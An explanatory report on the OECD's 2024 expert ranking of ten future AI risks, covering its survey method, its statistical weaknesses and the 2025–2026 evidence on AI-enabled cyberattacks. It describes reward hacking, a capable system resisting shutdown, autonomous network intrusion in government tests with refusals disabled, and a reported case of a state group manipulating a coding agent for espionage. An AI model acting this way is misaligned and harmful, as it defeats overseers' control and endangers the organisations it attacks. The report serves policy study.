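# The OECD's 2024 expert ranking of future AI risks

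## What did the OECD's experts rank, and which ten risks came out on top?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an international organisation that advises governments on economic and social policy. On 14 November 2024 it published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, a 71-page paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect societies over the medium and long term. The OECD listed ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities, drawing on published research and the views of its Expert Group on AI Futures, a panel of researchers, company staff, officials and campaigners it had surveyed the year before. The list of risks begins with cyberattacks and ends with inequality.

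### The OECD and its Expert Group

The OECD had 38 member countries when it set up the Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023. National delegates meet in committees and working parties to compare policies and propose common solutions, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, supplies them with analysis. The Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) mainly helps governments apply the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD calls the world's first intergovernmental standards on AI. Outside experts advise AIGO informally through a network created in 2020, which has separate groups for subjects such as AI incidents and the climate effects of computing. The Expert Group is part of this network, and the OECD runs it together with its Strategic Foresight Unit, which uses scenarios and similar methods to help governments prepare for several possible futures.

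At its first meeting, on 13 July 2023, the group had 54 members from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. A year later it had more than 65. Its three co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German federal official.

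The OECD's attendance list for that first meeting shows an unusual but welcome mix of people. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio attended, as did Toby Ord of Oxford and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Sony sent people, and so did the AI Now Institute and Access Now, which are better known for criticising such companies. Officials came from Britain, Japan, Israel and the European Commission. The members disagreed from the first day about whether AI with general, human-level abilities was coming, whether it could threaten humanity's existence, and how much time the group should spend on the question when narrower systems were already causing trouble. They agreed to air all of these views and not to force a consensus. Some also worried that the OECD would end up setting standards that developing countries would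 be left to adopt.

The OECD labels the paper a policy paper and published it in the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, a series that also contains working papers. According to the OECD's account of the group's June 2024 meeting, members were then commenting on a draft. The Secretariat was to incorporate their comments and send the text to AIGO for review before publication. The assessment therefore has more standing than a blog post but much less than the AI Principles, and it does not bind any government. The Secretariat combined the members' views with its own reading of the research, so the assessment is more than a tally of votes.

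### From 131 items to thirty

OECD staff first collected possible risks, benefits and policies from research and earlier events, and the group's members then added to the list and corrected it in a round of brainstorming. After the group's second meeting, the OECD (2024) recorded 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", meaning things governments might do. To narrow the list, members began scoring every item from 0 to 10 in August 2023, once for its importance and once for how much governments could do about it. Each member had to give 262 scores, and some complained about the length of the exercise.

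By June 2024 the totals had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks and 66 policy options. The meeting records contain no explanation. The most likely explanation is that the Secretariat merged overlapping items, but that is a guess. The top ten therefore came from a slightly different list of risks than the one members had in the summer of 2023.

| | In the 2023 survey | By June 2024 | In the assessment | Share of the June 2024 list |
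|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 21 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Risks | 43 | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Policy options | 67 | 66 | 10 | 15% |

The three lists differ greatly in length, but each has ten priorities. Nearly half of the benefits became priorities, compared with about a quarter of the risks, so the top ten risks are a more selective group than the top ten benefits.

Several of the potential benefits the experts ranked are the opposite of risks on their list. Faster scientific discovery comes first and economic growth second. Third is a reduction in poverty and inequality, while worse inequality is the tenth risk. The benefits also include better production and distribution of information and more transparent institutions, while the risks include disinformation and the opacity of AI itself. Often the same mechanism could produce either the benefit or the harm, depending on who controls the technology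 and under what rules.

### The ten priority risks

The table follows the order and headings of *AI's potential futures*, the OECD's short summary of the assessment. The last column classifies the risks by type, and the next part explains this classification.

| Place | Risk, as the OECD's summary words it | In plain words | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sophisticated cyber threats | Attackers with little skill use AI to write convincing scam messages or to find weak points in systems such as power grids. | Misuse |
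| 2 | Manipulation and disinformation | People deceive others on a large scale with AI-made text, images and video, and trust in media and democracy erodes. | Misuse |
| 3 | Competitive race dynamics | Companies and countries put speed before safety and release AI without enough testing. | Structural condition |
| 4 | Misaligned objectives | AI systems pursue objectives that differ from what people intend or value. | Accident |
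| 5 | Excessive power concentration | A few companies in a few countries control advanced AI, and everyone else comes to depend on them. | Structural condition |
| 6 | AI incidents and disasters in critical systems | AI fails in a hospital, a transport network, a financial market or a water supply. | Accident |
| 7 | Invasive surveillance and privacy invasions | Authorities or companies use AI to track people, for example by their faces, or to censor them in real time. | Misuse |
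| 8 | Government incapacity to keep up with technological change | Rules lag behind the technology, and it stays unclear who is responsible for what. | Weak governance |
| 9 | Opacity and accountability issues | Nobody can explain why a system reached its decision, so faults are hard to find and to correct. | Weak governance |
| 10 | Exacerbation of inequality | Wealthier countries and people get more out of AI, and the gap to the rest widens. | Structural condition |

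The summary's headings are shorter than the assessment's own wording. In the paper's abstract, the OECD writes of the "facilitation of increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks", which makes it clear that AI helps human attackers. The abstract also adds fraud and harm to democracy to the second risk, and poverty to the tenth. It mentions only five of the ten risks. DataGuidance's *International*, a notice from a legal news service, covers eight, leaving out concentration of power and inequality. Both list the risks in the same order as the summary, so the order in the table is fairly secure.

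Some of the headings include harms of very different severity. The OECD's example of misaligned objectives is a system that sorts job applications and repeats the discrimination in the company's past hiring decisions. That is a familiar problem, serious for the applicants but not catastrophic. In the same entry, however, the OECD warns that misalignment could have catastrophic consequences as AI becomes more autonomous. The entry on concentration of power ranges from dependence on a handful of suppliers to authoritarian rule by those who control the key systems, a possibility the OECD attributes to "some experts". Citing "the fourth risk" or "the fifth risk" is therefore ambiguous without specifying which harm is meant.

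The sixth risk, by contrast, covers only failures in critical systems, where a single error can kill people or cut off a city's electricity. The OECD counts a wider range of harms when it tracks AI incidents: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

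The assessment's title refers to *future* risks, and the group's members had agreed to avoid present-day problems, which other OECD groups cover. Yet in the summary, the OECD describes all ten risks as "present today". The two descriptions can both be right if each risk already exists in a mild form and could become much worse. Phishing messages written with AI were common by 2024, for example, while an AI-assisted attack that blacked out a national grid was still a worry about the future. The list therefore favours risks whose early forms are already visible.

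### Misuse, accidents, structural conditions and weak governance

The ten risks differ in how the harm comes about. Some are cases of misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Cyberattacks and disinformation clearly belong in this group. Surveillance mostly does too, although a company that monitors its staff may see this as ordinary management and intend no harm.

Accidents are harms that nobody intended. Failures in critical systems are a clear example. Misaligned objectives also count, because the company with the biased hiring software did not mean to discriminate, and its software did what its training rewarded.

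Race dynamics, concentration of power and inequality are structural conditions that arise from the way companies, countries and markets relate to each other. It is often impossible to say who is to blame or when things went wrong. For example, a laboratory that shortens its safety tests because a competitor is about to release a new model may be acting reasonably from its own point of view.

The remaining two risks, slow government and opacity, are weaknesses in the response to AI. Opacity could be grouped elsewhere, since it begins as a technical property. Modern AI consists of neural networks with billions of numerical settings, and even their developers often cannot trace how they produced a given answer. This becomes a governance problem when a patient or a court wants a reason for a decision and nobody can give one.

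On the day the assessment came out, Bengio and a colleague presented the Expert Group with the draft of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (OECD, 2025). The draft sorts risks more coarsely, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond closely to misuse and accidents. Everything else on the OECD's list would have to count as "systemic", which would lose the distinction between pressures that make AI more dangerous and institutions that fail to cope with it. That distinction matters because governments can act on their own institutions fairly directly, but would find it harder to end a race between rival powers.

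By this count, the list has three risks of misuse, two of accident, three structural conditions and two weaknesses of governance. Half of it concerns the circumstances in which people build, sell and regulate AI, so it is less about malicious use than its first two entries suggest.

Several of the ten risks contribute to others. The OECD calls opacity a "cross-cutting risk" that can worsen many others. It links race dynamics to inadequate testing, which makes both misalignment and accidents more likely. It also links concentration of power to deeper inequality and, in extreme cases, to widespread surveillance.

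The ten risks overlap. Suppose a software company rushes out an AI system for managing a power grid because a rival is about to do the same (the third risk on the list). The regulator has no rules for testing such systems (eighth), the operator can't tell why the software sometimes makes strange choices (ninth), and the system shuts down half a region (sixth). Because one event can involve several risks, it makes little sense to add the ten together or to treat them as separate dangers, each with its own probability. A risk in the lower half may also deserve attention because reducing it would reduce one ranked higher. For example, better explanations of what AI systems are doing would help prevent disasters in critical systems.

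### The 28 risks that fell away

Twenty-eight of the 38 risks did not make the top ten. Neither the OECD's summary nor its records of the group's meetings list them, so most cannot be identified from these documents. *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook*, gives a few more details. It reports that members of the Expert Group rated loss of human control over AI as both one of the most important risks and one of the least important. Loss of control has no heading of its own among the ten. The chapter also reports that the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values scored as one of the most important risks in the survey. That concern evidently survived, in some form, as the fourth priority risk.

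None of the ten headings concerns jobs, although the OECD had named job displacement as a potential risk when it founded the group, and preparing workers for disruption is one of the ten policy priorities. None concerns copyright or the pollution of the internet with false AI-generated material, both of which the OECD discussed at some length in the 2024 chapter. Weapons and AI's energy and water use have no headings either. Bias also lacks one, but it appears as the example under misaligned objectives, so the list can cover a subject without giving it a heading. The published records do not show whether the other concerns were separate items among the 38, parts of broader items, or absent from the start.

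### Misalignment, loss of control, AGI and catastrophe

Much of the argument over the list turns on four terms that people often run together.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues objectives that differ from what people intend or value. It usually starts when developers train a system to maximise something they can measure in place of what they want. They cannot program "be useful to the reader" into a social media feed, for example, so they have the system maximise the time people spend on the site. The system then learns to show extreme articles because they keep people reading, which raises its score but leaves readers worse off. Researchers call this "reward hacking", meaning that a model finds an unforeseen way of earning its reward. Such misalignment requires neither great intelligence nor ill will.

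*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The social media feed is misaligned, but its owner can still switch it off. The OECD's chapter describes two ways of losing control that worry some experts. First, a system pursuing almost any objective will fail to reach it if somebody turns the system off, so a capable enough system might come to resist shutdown as an intermediate goal, without anybody having programmed it to. Second, if AI systems learned to improve themselves, they might change faster than people could follow. Critics, among whom the chapter cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reply that such systems may be extremely hard to build, and that the worry is premature while its basic terms have no agreed definition.

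*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. In the 2024 chapter, the OECD calls AGI controversial and treats it as the level of ability that loss of control is thought to require, but notes that many other risks do not depend on it. The Expert Group never reached agreement on AGI. Its founding document described a broad expert consensus that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI. By June 2024, some members wanted a separate line of work on what to do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others doubted that the concept was coherent, and one member said that big technology companies often drove the discussion to attract funding. The OECD also mentions a more modest concept, "artificial capable intelligence", for systems that need little supervision and could transform an economy without matching people at everything.

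A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of societies. A risk to the survival or whole future of humanity is usually called *existential*. The threshold for catastrophe is a matter of choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later survey of experts, gives more than a million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion US dollars as examples of catastrophic harm. A bad enough cyberattack or financial crash could cost that much and leave every society intact, so by this measure several of the OECD's ten risks could become catastrophic without any machine escaping human control.

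## How was the order produced, and what does a high place mean?

The order comes from a questionnaire that the Expert Group filled in during the late summer and autumn of 2023, though staff edited the list afterwards. As far as the OECD's published records show, a high place means that the experts, on average, thought it important for governments to pay attention to a risk. That is different from calling it the most likely, the deadliest or the easiest to prevent.

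### From questionnaire to printed list

In July 2023 the OECD told members about a possible questionnaire to help the group choose its future work and inform a stocktaking report that staff were already writing. By August, when the survey opened, its question had broadened to what governments should focus on.

The OECD showed members the early results on 18 and 20 September. Answers that arrived later changed the results, so staff left the figures out of the meeting record and promised to publish the final ones in two reports, one on benefits and risks and one on solutions. The assessment covers all three topics in a single paper and seems to have replaced both reports. An annex to the September record is headed "Elements and early findings of the expert group survey" but contains only a list of participants.

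The OECD mentioned one survey and no second round of scoring when it recapped the group's first year in June 2024, so the scores behind the November 2024 paper were probably about a year old when it came out. In the meantime, the Secretariat had shortened the list of risks and collected comments on its draft. Either step could have changed an item's place or wording, and the meeting records do not show which items changed.

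### What the experts had to score

For the importance score, the OECD asked how important it was that governments focus on an item. Members were to weigh how large its effects could be and how probable they were. The questionnaire gave six reference points:

| Importance score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Of no importance to governments and the international community |
| 2 | Of marginal importance |
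| 4 | Somewhat important |
| 6 | Important, but not among the most important issues |
| 8 | Among the most important issues |
| 10 | The most important issue |

Experts could read this scale in different ways. Read literally, it allows only one of the 131 items to be the most important issue, so a strict expert would give a single 10, while a generous one might give a dozen. It's also unclear whether an 8 is relative to other AI issues or to all the issues a government faces, including wars and pensions. An expert who took the second view would score everything lower. The order wouldn't change as long as that expert scored every item, because all the averages would fall by the same amount. But experts who used the whole scale had more influence on the order than those who put everything between 6 and 8.

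To score actionability, members had to assume that the political will to act existed and judge how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, preferably with the next 10 to 20 years in mind. A 0 meant governments could do nothing meaningful about a risk, even together. A 5 meant they might succeed in part, or only with unusually large resources or very broad cooperation. A 10 meant they could almost certainly remove nearly all of the risk.

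The assumption of political will means that a treaty no parliament would ratify could still score well if it would work once in force. The instructions for the importance score did not mention a time period, so one expert may have been thinking about the next election and another about the 2040s.

### The four quadrants

The OECD plotted each item on a chart with importance on one axis and actionability on the other, which divided the items into four groups. It later renamed three of the groups.

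| | High actionability | Low actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | "Policy opportunities" (at first "low-hanging fruit") | "Heightened attention needed" (at first "dedicated attention needed") |
| **Low importance** | "Nice to haves" | "Not high priority" (at first "not worth it") |

Some members worried that readers would take a low actionability score to mean that an item did not matter, when it only meant that governments would find the item hard to act on. The Secretariat agreed to make this clear in its reports.

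It also calculated the variance of each item to show where the experts disagreed. Two risks could appear at the same point on the chart even if the experts disagreed much more about one than the other.

A risk probably did not have to be actionable to get into the top ten. The nearest thing to a selection rule in the OECD's meeting records is from June 2024, when the OECD described the coming report as one that "prioritises the top 10 most important items" in each category and did not mention actionability.

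Staff did use both scores to prepare scenarios for the group's November 2023 meeting. They took themes from the top 20% of items by importance, and only from those that were also in the upper half for actionability. The resulting undesirable futures included misuse by malicious actors, an international race to the bottom on safety, harmful concentration of power, and benefits that go to a select few. These resemble several of the ten priority risks, so some of the later top ten evidently scored well on both scales in the early results. Surveillance and failures in critical systems, which also reached the final ten, do not appear as separate themes. They may have missed the cut on either score, or staff may have counted them under the broad theme of ungoverned "high-risk models and applications".

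### Is it a strict ranking?

The published descriptions do not explain how the order was produced or what a high place means. In its summary, the OECD numbers the risks from 1 to 10 but does not state that the first is worse than the second. It numbers the benefits in the same way, and the numbering may only be a choice of web page layout. The paper's abstract refers only to "ten priority risks".

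There are reasons to think the order is meaningful. If staff picked the ten most important items by score, they would naturally have printed them in that order. The abstract and the summary also follow the same order, which would be odd if nobody cared about it, although one may have been copied from the other.

Some survey results on the policy options were published, and they allow a rough check. The OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter listed five solutions that members agreed were the most important: liability rules, a duty for AI to disclose that it is AI, research on evaluating systems and preventing harm, red lines, and controlled training and deployment of high-risk systems. Liability also comes first among the ten policy priorities in the OECD's summary, but the lists differ after that. Red lines move up from fourth to second, and research on safety drops from third to sixth.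 Disclosure is third, but now concerns how developers built and tested a system. Controlled training no longer has its own heading and may have become part of risk management.

The list in the chapter may not be in order of score either, and staff may have treated the risks differently from the policies. Still, the comparison suggests that the Secretariat regrouped and reworded items before putting them in their final order. It is safest to read the risks as roughly in order of importance and to ignore differences of one or two places.

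The meeting records, the chapter and the summary also don't include the number of experts who answered or any average scores. Probably no more than about 50 answered. The OECD's list for the July 2023 meeting had 54 people, five of whom were its own staff or advisers, which leaves 49 possible voters if those five did not vote. This is approximate because the membership was already changing by September. For a later survey on risk thresholds for advanced AI, the OECD did report that 166 members of its expert network took part.

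With so few respondents, small differences between averages mean very little. Suppose that 30 experts answered and that the average scores of 38 risks were spread evenly between 5 and 9. Neighbouring risks would then be about 0.11 points apart. If one more expert scored a risk four points below its average, that average would fall by 0.13, enough to move the risk down a place. In the 2023 survey, some answers did arrive late, after the September meeting, and the OECD noted that some items might have changed category as a result.

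### What an average hides

Averages can also hide disagreement. In a hypothetical example, ten experts score two risks, A and B, and only risks averaging at least 6.5 make the list. All ten give A a 7, while five give B a 10 and the other five give it a 2. A makes the list with an average of 7, and B misses it with an average of 6, even though half the experts scored B higher than A.

A's mean score is 7. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 because every score is 7. B's mean score is (5 × 10 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 6. Every score for B is 4 points from the mean, so its variance is 4² = 16.

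| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | ten 7s | five 10s, five 2s |
| Average | 7 | 6 |
| Variance | 0 | 16 |
| Experts who give 8 or more | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Result of a cut at 6.5 | stays | falls away |

The cut keeps A and removes B, even though half the panel called B the most important issue and nobody gave A the 8 needed to count as one of the most important. If the rule had been to count the experts who gave 8 or more, B would have ranked well above A.

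In this example, B averages a 6, a moderate rating that no panel member thinks it deserves. In the real survey, the known case most like B is loss of control, which some members rated among the most important risks and others among the least.

The average is defensible because it counts every expert equally, and a middle score is a reasonable compromise if nobody can tell which half of the panel is right about B. But this only works if the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 8 to 10 adds as much importance as going from 2 to 4. The OECD's verbal reference points do not guarantee equal steps.

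Suppose instead that every two points stand for ten times as much expected harm. A score of 2 then equals 10 units of harm, a 7 about 3,200 and a 10 100,000. A averages about 3,200 units and B about 50,000, so B is roughly sixteen times as important as A on this scale, even though the experts' answers are the same. The real relation between score and harm is unknown, and each expert may have had a different one in mind.

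When variance is high, the average is a poor summary, and somebody should ask the experts why they disagree. High variance doesn't show that a risk is important, because half the panel may be wrong, or the experts may have understood the item in different ways.

### Probability and magnitude in one number

The importance score combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and readers cannot separate the two afterwards. For example, an AI failure that happens every year and costs a billion dollars has the same expected annual loss, a billion dollars, as one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year but would cost a trillion. An expert who multiplied probability by magnitude would give both the same score.

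Governments would have to handle the yearly failure and the rare one quite differently. They can collect data on the yearly failure, adjust the rules and let insurers cover the losses. They get no practice with the rare one, and would have to spend money for decades to prevent something that may never happen. Readers can't tell the two kinds of risk apart from a list ordered by importance alone.

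The scores also don't show why experts disagree. If one expert gives a risk a 9 and another gives it a 3, the second may think that the event is very unlikely, or that it is likely but would do little damage. Evidence on how often such events occur could settle a disagreement about likelihood, but would be of little use in one about damage.

The importance scores may also reflect views about the role of governments, because experts rated how important it is that *governments* focus on each item. An expert who believed that companies were already dealing with a problem could reasonably have given it a lower score without thinking it any less dangerous. An expert who thought that governments could do nothing about a problem might also have scored it lower on importance, even though actionability had its own scale.

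### Why the size of an item matters

A risk's place also depends on how broadly it is defined. Suppose a questionnaire has one item called "disinformation", which scores 8 and takes one place in the top ten. If its designers split that item into faked election videos, fraud with cloned voices and mass-produced propaganda, and these score 8.1, 7.9 and 7.8, the subject could take three places and push the bottom two risks off the list, even though the experts' opinions haven't changed.

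Merging two risks turns two places into one, and staff who do this after the survey have to decide where the combined risk belongs. If they merged the risks in eleventh and fourteenth place and averaged the two scores, the combined risk would stay out of the top ten. But experts asked about the combined risk would probably have scored it at least as high as either part, because it contains both harms.

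This matters because several of the assessment's headings are very broad. If the experts had scored wrong diagnoses, traffic accidents and power cuts separately instead of together as failures in critical systems, some might have ranked well below tenth. Some of the 28 risks that were dropped may also have been narrow ones that would have ranked higher as part of a broader item.

At least one item seems to have changed between the survey and the list of priority risks. The survey item on alignment that the OECD's chapter mentions was a gap in research, while the fourth priority risk is misaligned objectives, a problem that such a gap could cause. An expert might well have scored the two differently.

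### What the members themselves criticised

The group discussed the survey while the results were still coming in. According to the OECD, members generally liked its design but had a fair number of objections. Of the 37 people listed as participants in the September sessions, 32 came from outside the OECD. The people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Sony who were on the July list were not on the September list, though IBM and Intel were represented.

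The members who complained about the survey's length thought it might have to be shortened before the OECD could use it with a wider audience. Even at 20 seconds per score, 262 scores take nearly an hour and a half. Tired people tend to answer carelessly, so the length could affect the quality of the answers as well as the members' comfort. The meeting record contains no reply to the complaint.

A more serious criticism was that people favour what they already know. Some experts saw this in the early results, where some answers about "safety" seemed stronger because members could grasp the subject. They thought this might also explain why members had rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits. If they were right, the survey partly measured how familiar each risk was in 2023, which is awkward for an exercise about the future. It would also help to explain why the final list consists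 of risks that already exist in some form. The OECD replied that later work would narrow its focus over time and rely more on hypothetical scenarios, to give members something concrete to think about.

Members also pointed out that the survey focused more on how large AI's effects would be than on how fast they would arrive. Speed changes how dangerous a risk is. If AI displaced a tenth of all office workers over thirty years, schools and labour markets could adjust, but over three years they probably could not. In response, the OECD said it would run forecasting exercises that focus more on time horizons.

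By June 2024 the OECD's foresight staff were preparing a follow-up forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind. The OECD planned to have experts estimate the probability of future benefits and risks that the group had identified, and to compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a good forecasting record who need not know much about AI. The exercise could separate probability from magnitude, which the survey had failed to do. However, the invitations were due to go out in July 2024, when the assessment was already in draft.

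Some experts also commented that the estimated harm depends on whether one expects people and institutions to learn and adapt. Others wanted separate scores for whether a solution had lasting funding and whether cities, businesses and communities would adopt it. The record contains no reply to either suggestion.

Several members wanted to do more with the disagreements. One proposal was to repeat the survey later and see who had changed their mind, similar to the Delphi method of questioning experts in several rounds. The OECD said it would consider whether this was feasible. Another proposal was to use the "Oxford Process", in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of what divides them. The Secretariat took note and promised to show members drafts so they could check whether the text described each dispute fairly.

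According to the OECD, on 14 November 2024, the day the assessment appeared, members asked for a clear procedure for handling internal disagreements. One suggested publishing the distribution of the experts' answers instead of relying on consensus. Publishing the distribution for the 2023 survey would show which of the ten priority risks had broad support and which the experts were divided on.

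## Why did cyberattacks and manipulation come first, and has the evidence borne that out?

The OECD's published records do not include the experts' reasons for their scores, but cyberattacks and manipulation were easy to picture when the survey opened in August 2023. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and scam emails and fake news stories were among the first harmful things people could make with it. Governments also had cybersecurity agencies to run and elections to protect, so both risks were fairly obvious answers to a question about what they should focus on.

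### How AI helps an attacker

Breaking into a company's network takes several steps. Attackers study the target and get a foothold, either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the company's software. They then look for passwords and poorly protected machines, and extend their access until they reach the data or equipment they want. Each step requires different knowledge, and attackers who lacked it once had to learn it or pay someone who had it. A language model can now explain the step or write the necessary program. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and act on the results, can carry out several steps without help.

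The OECD based its case on AI removing this skill barrier. It feared that AI-assisted attacks could compromise national security, disrupt infrastructure and undermine trust in digital systems. Its *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter also noted a concern that the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure could let attackers cause physical harm.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password, is the easiest part to measure. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link when AI had researched them and written the message, the same share as for messages by human experts, while 12% clicked the link in generic phishing emails. The AI did the work at a tiny fraction of what the human experts cost.

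Finding software flaws is harder. Somebody has to read large amounts of code, guess where the programmers made a mistake, and test the guess. Most guesses are wrong, so many flaws survive for years because nobody has thought looking for them was worth an expert's time. AI can make thousands of guesses for little money, and a company checking its own product can use it as easily as a criminal can.

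Lower costs also make more targets worth attacking. Suppose an attack takes $20,000 of skilled labour and works one time in ten. Each success then costs $200,000, so only rich targets are worth attacking. If the labour costs $200 and the success rate stays the same, each success costs $2,000, and a dentist's practice is worth attacking too.

### Where the 8% figure came from

The best-known figure for this risk, an 8% increase in cyberattacks in 2023, does not hold up. PPC Land, a marketing news site, wrote that, according to the assessment, generative AI had contributed to this increase, particularly in phishing and ransomware (extortion by locking or stealing a victim's data).

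The figure very probably comes from the security company Check Point, whose *2023 Mid-Year Cyber Security Report*, published in August 2023, reported an 8% rise in weekly attacks in the second quarter of that year, the largest in two years. The figure covers a single quarter and relies on the company's own data. Check Point didn't attribute the rise to AI. It said criminals were combining new and old techniques, and warned readers not to worry only about the latest technology.

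The causal claim seems to have entered through the publicity. Check Point Research's promotional page mentioned the 8% rise in the same sentence as AI and USB sticks, which criminals were using to carry malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence and USBs Drive 8% Rise in Cyber-Attacks* then attributed the rise to both. PPC Land's version omits the USB sticks and attributes it to generative AI alone. That wording may be PPC Land's rather than the OECD's.

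An 8% rise could not have shown much about AI anyway, because the number of attacks also changes with wars, new criminal groups and better detection. A newer, larger figure has the same weakness. *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026), an entry on the OECD's incident monitor, reports a record 1,968 attacks a week in 2025, up 70% since 2023, and attributes the rise to attackers using AI and automation. AI wrote that summary, and the OECD states that the monitor does not represent its official views. The weekly figure is presumably an average per organisation, since it would be very low for the whole world.

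### What the models could do by December 2026

Capability tests provide much better evidence. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model averaged 16.

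The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In the hardest, Zero Energy, the testers did not plant a route for the model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, weakly defended company | Research company with stronger security controls |
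| Route in | Planted by the testers | None planted |
| First result reported | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Successful runs | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the median successful run cost about $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

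The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even a 78% success rate on a network that experts designed to be hard would be much better than 3 in 10 on an easy one.

The models also went beyond known techniques. According to Thesis9, the institute saw them form and test hypotheses about the network and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. The institute had spent five months designing and securing the Zero Energy range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

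Several conditions limit the result. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so members of the public could not simply repeat the test. The network had automated defences but no security staff to monitor it and respond, so the test provides no evidence about whether the models could evade human defenders. The network had no cloud systems or real users, and was smaller than most company networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

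Some of these conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users for them to trick. The institute treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Tests by the security company Irregular also show improvement, though not perfect scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite", which suggests that well-built real systems could still withstand attacks by the best models, at least within the limits of that test.

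The pace surprised the testers as well. The institute tracks the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, these rates would multiply the length by 2.8 and 5.9 respectively, and later models improved even faster.

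Safeguards only help while the capable models belong to companies that apply them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. In 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* put two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If this gap also held for GPT-6 Astra, which the institute was already testing in September 2026, criminals could download a comparable model in the first half of 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and the institute warned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

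### What attackers have done with it

Real attacks lag behind the tests, but by less each year. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it to spy on companies and government agencies. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion disclosed that month, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. That estimate comes from Anthropic, which had the best view of the operation but also had an interest in how capable its product looked.

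According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), found that at the start of 2026 nobody had yet reported a cyberattack carried out without human involvement. The report described agents that lost track of what they were doing, issued irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors. The Zero Energy result shows that models can now do more than the report described, though it doesn't show that criminals are running attacks of this kind.

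In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found criminals with a "zero-day" exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* says the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

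For much of the year, however, the data did not show the expected wave of attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, officials still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

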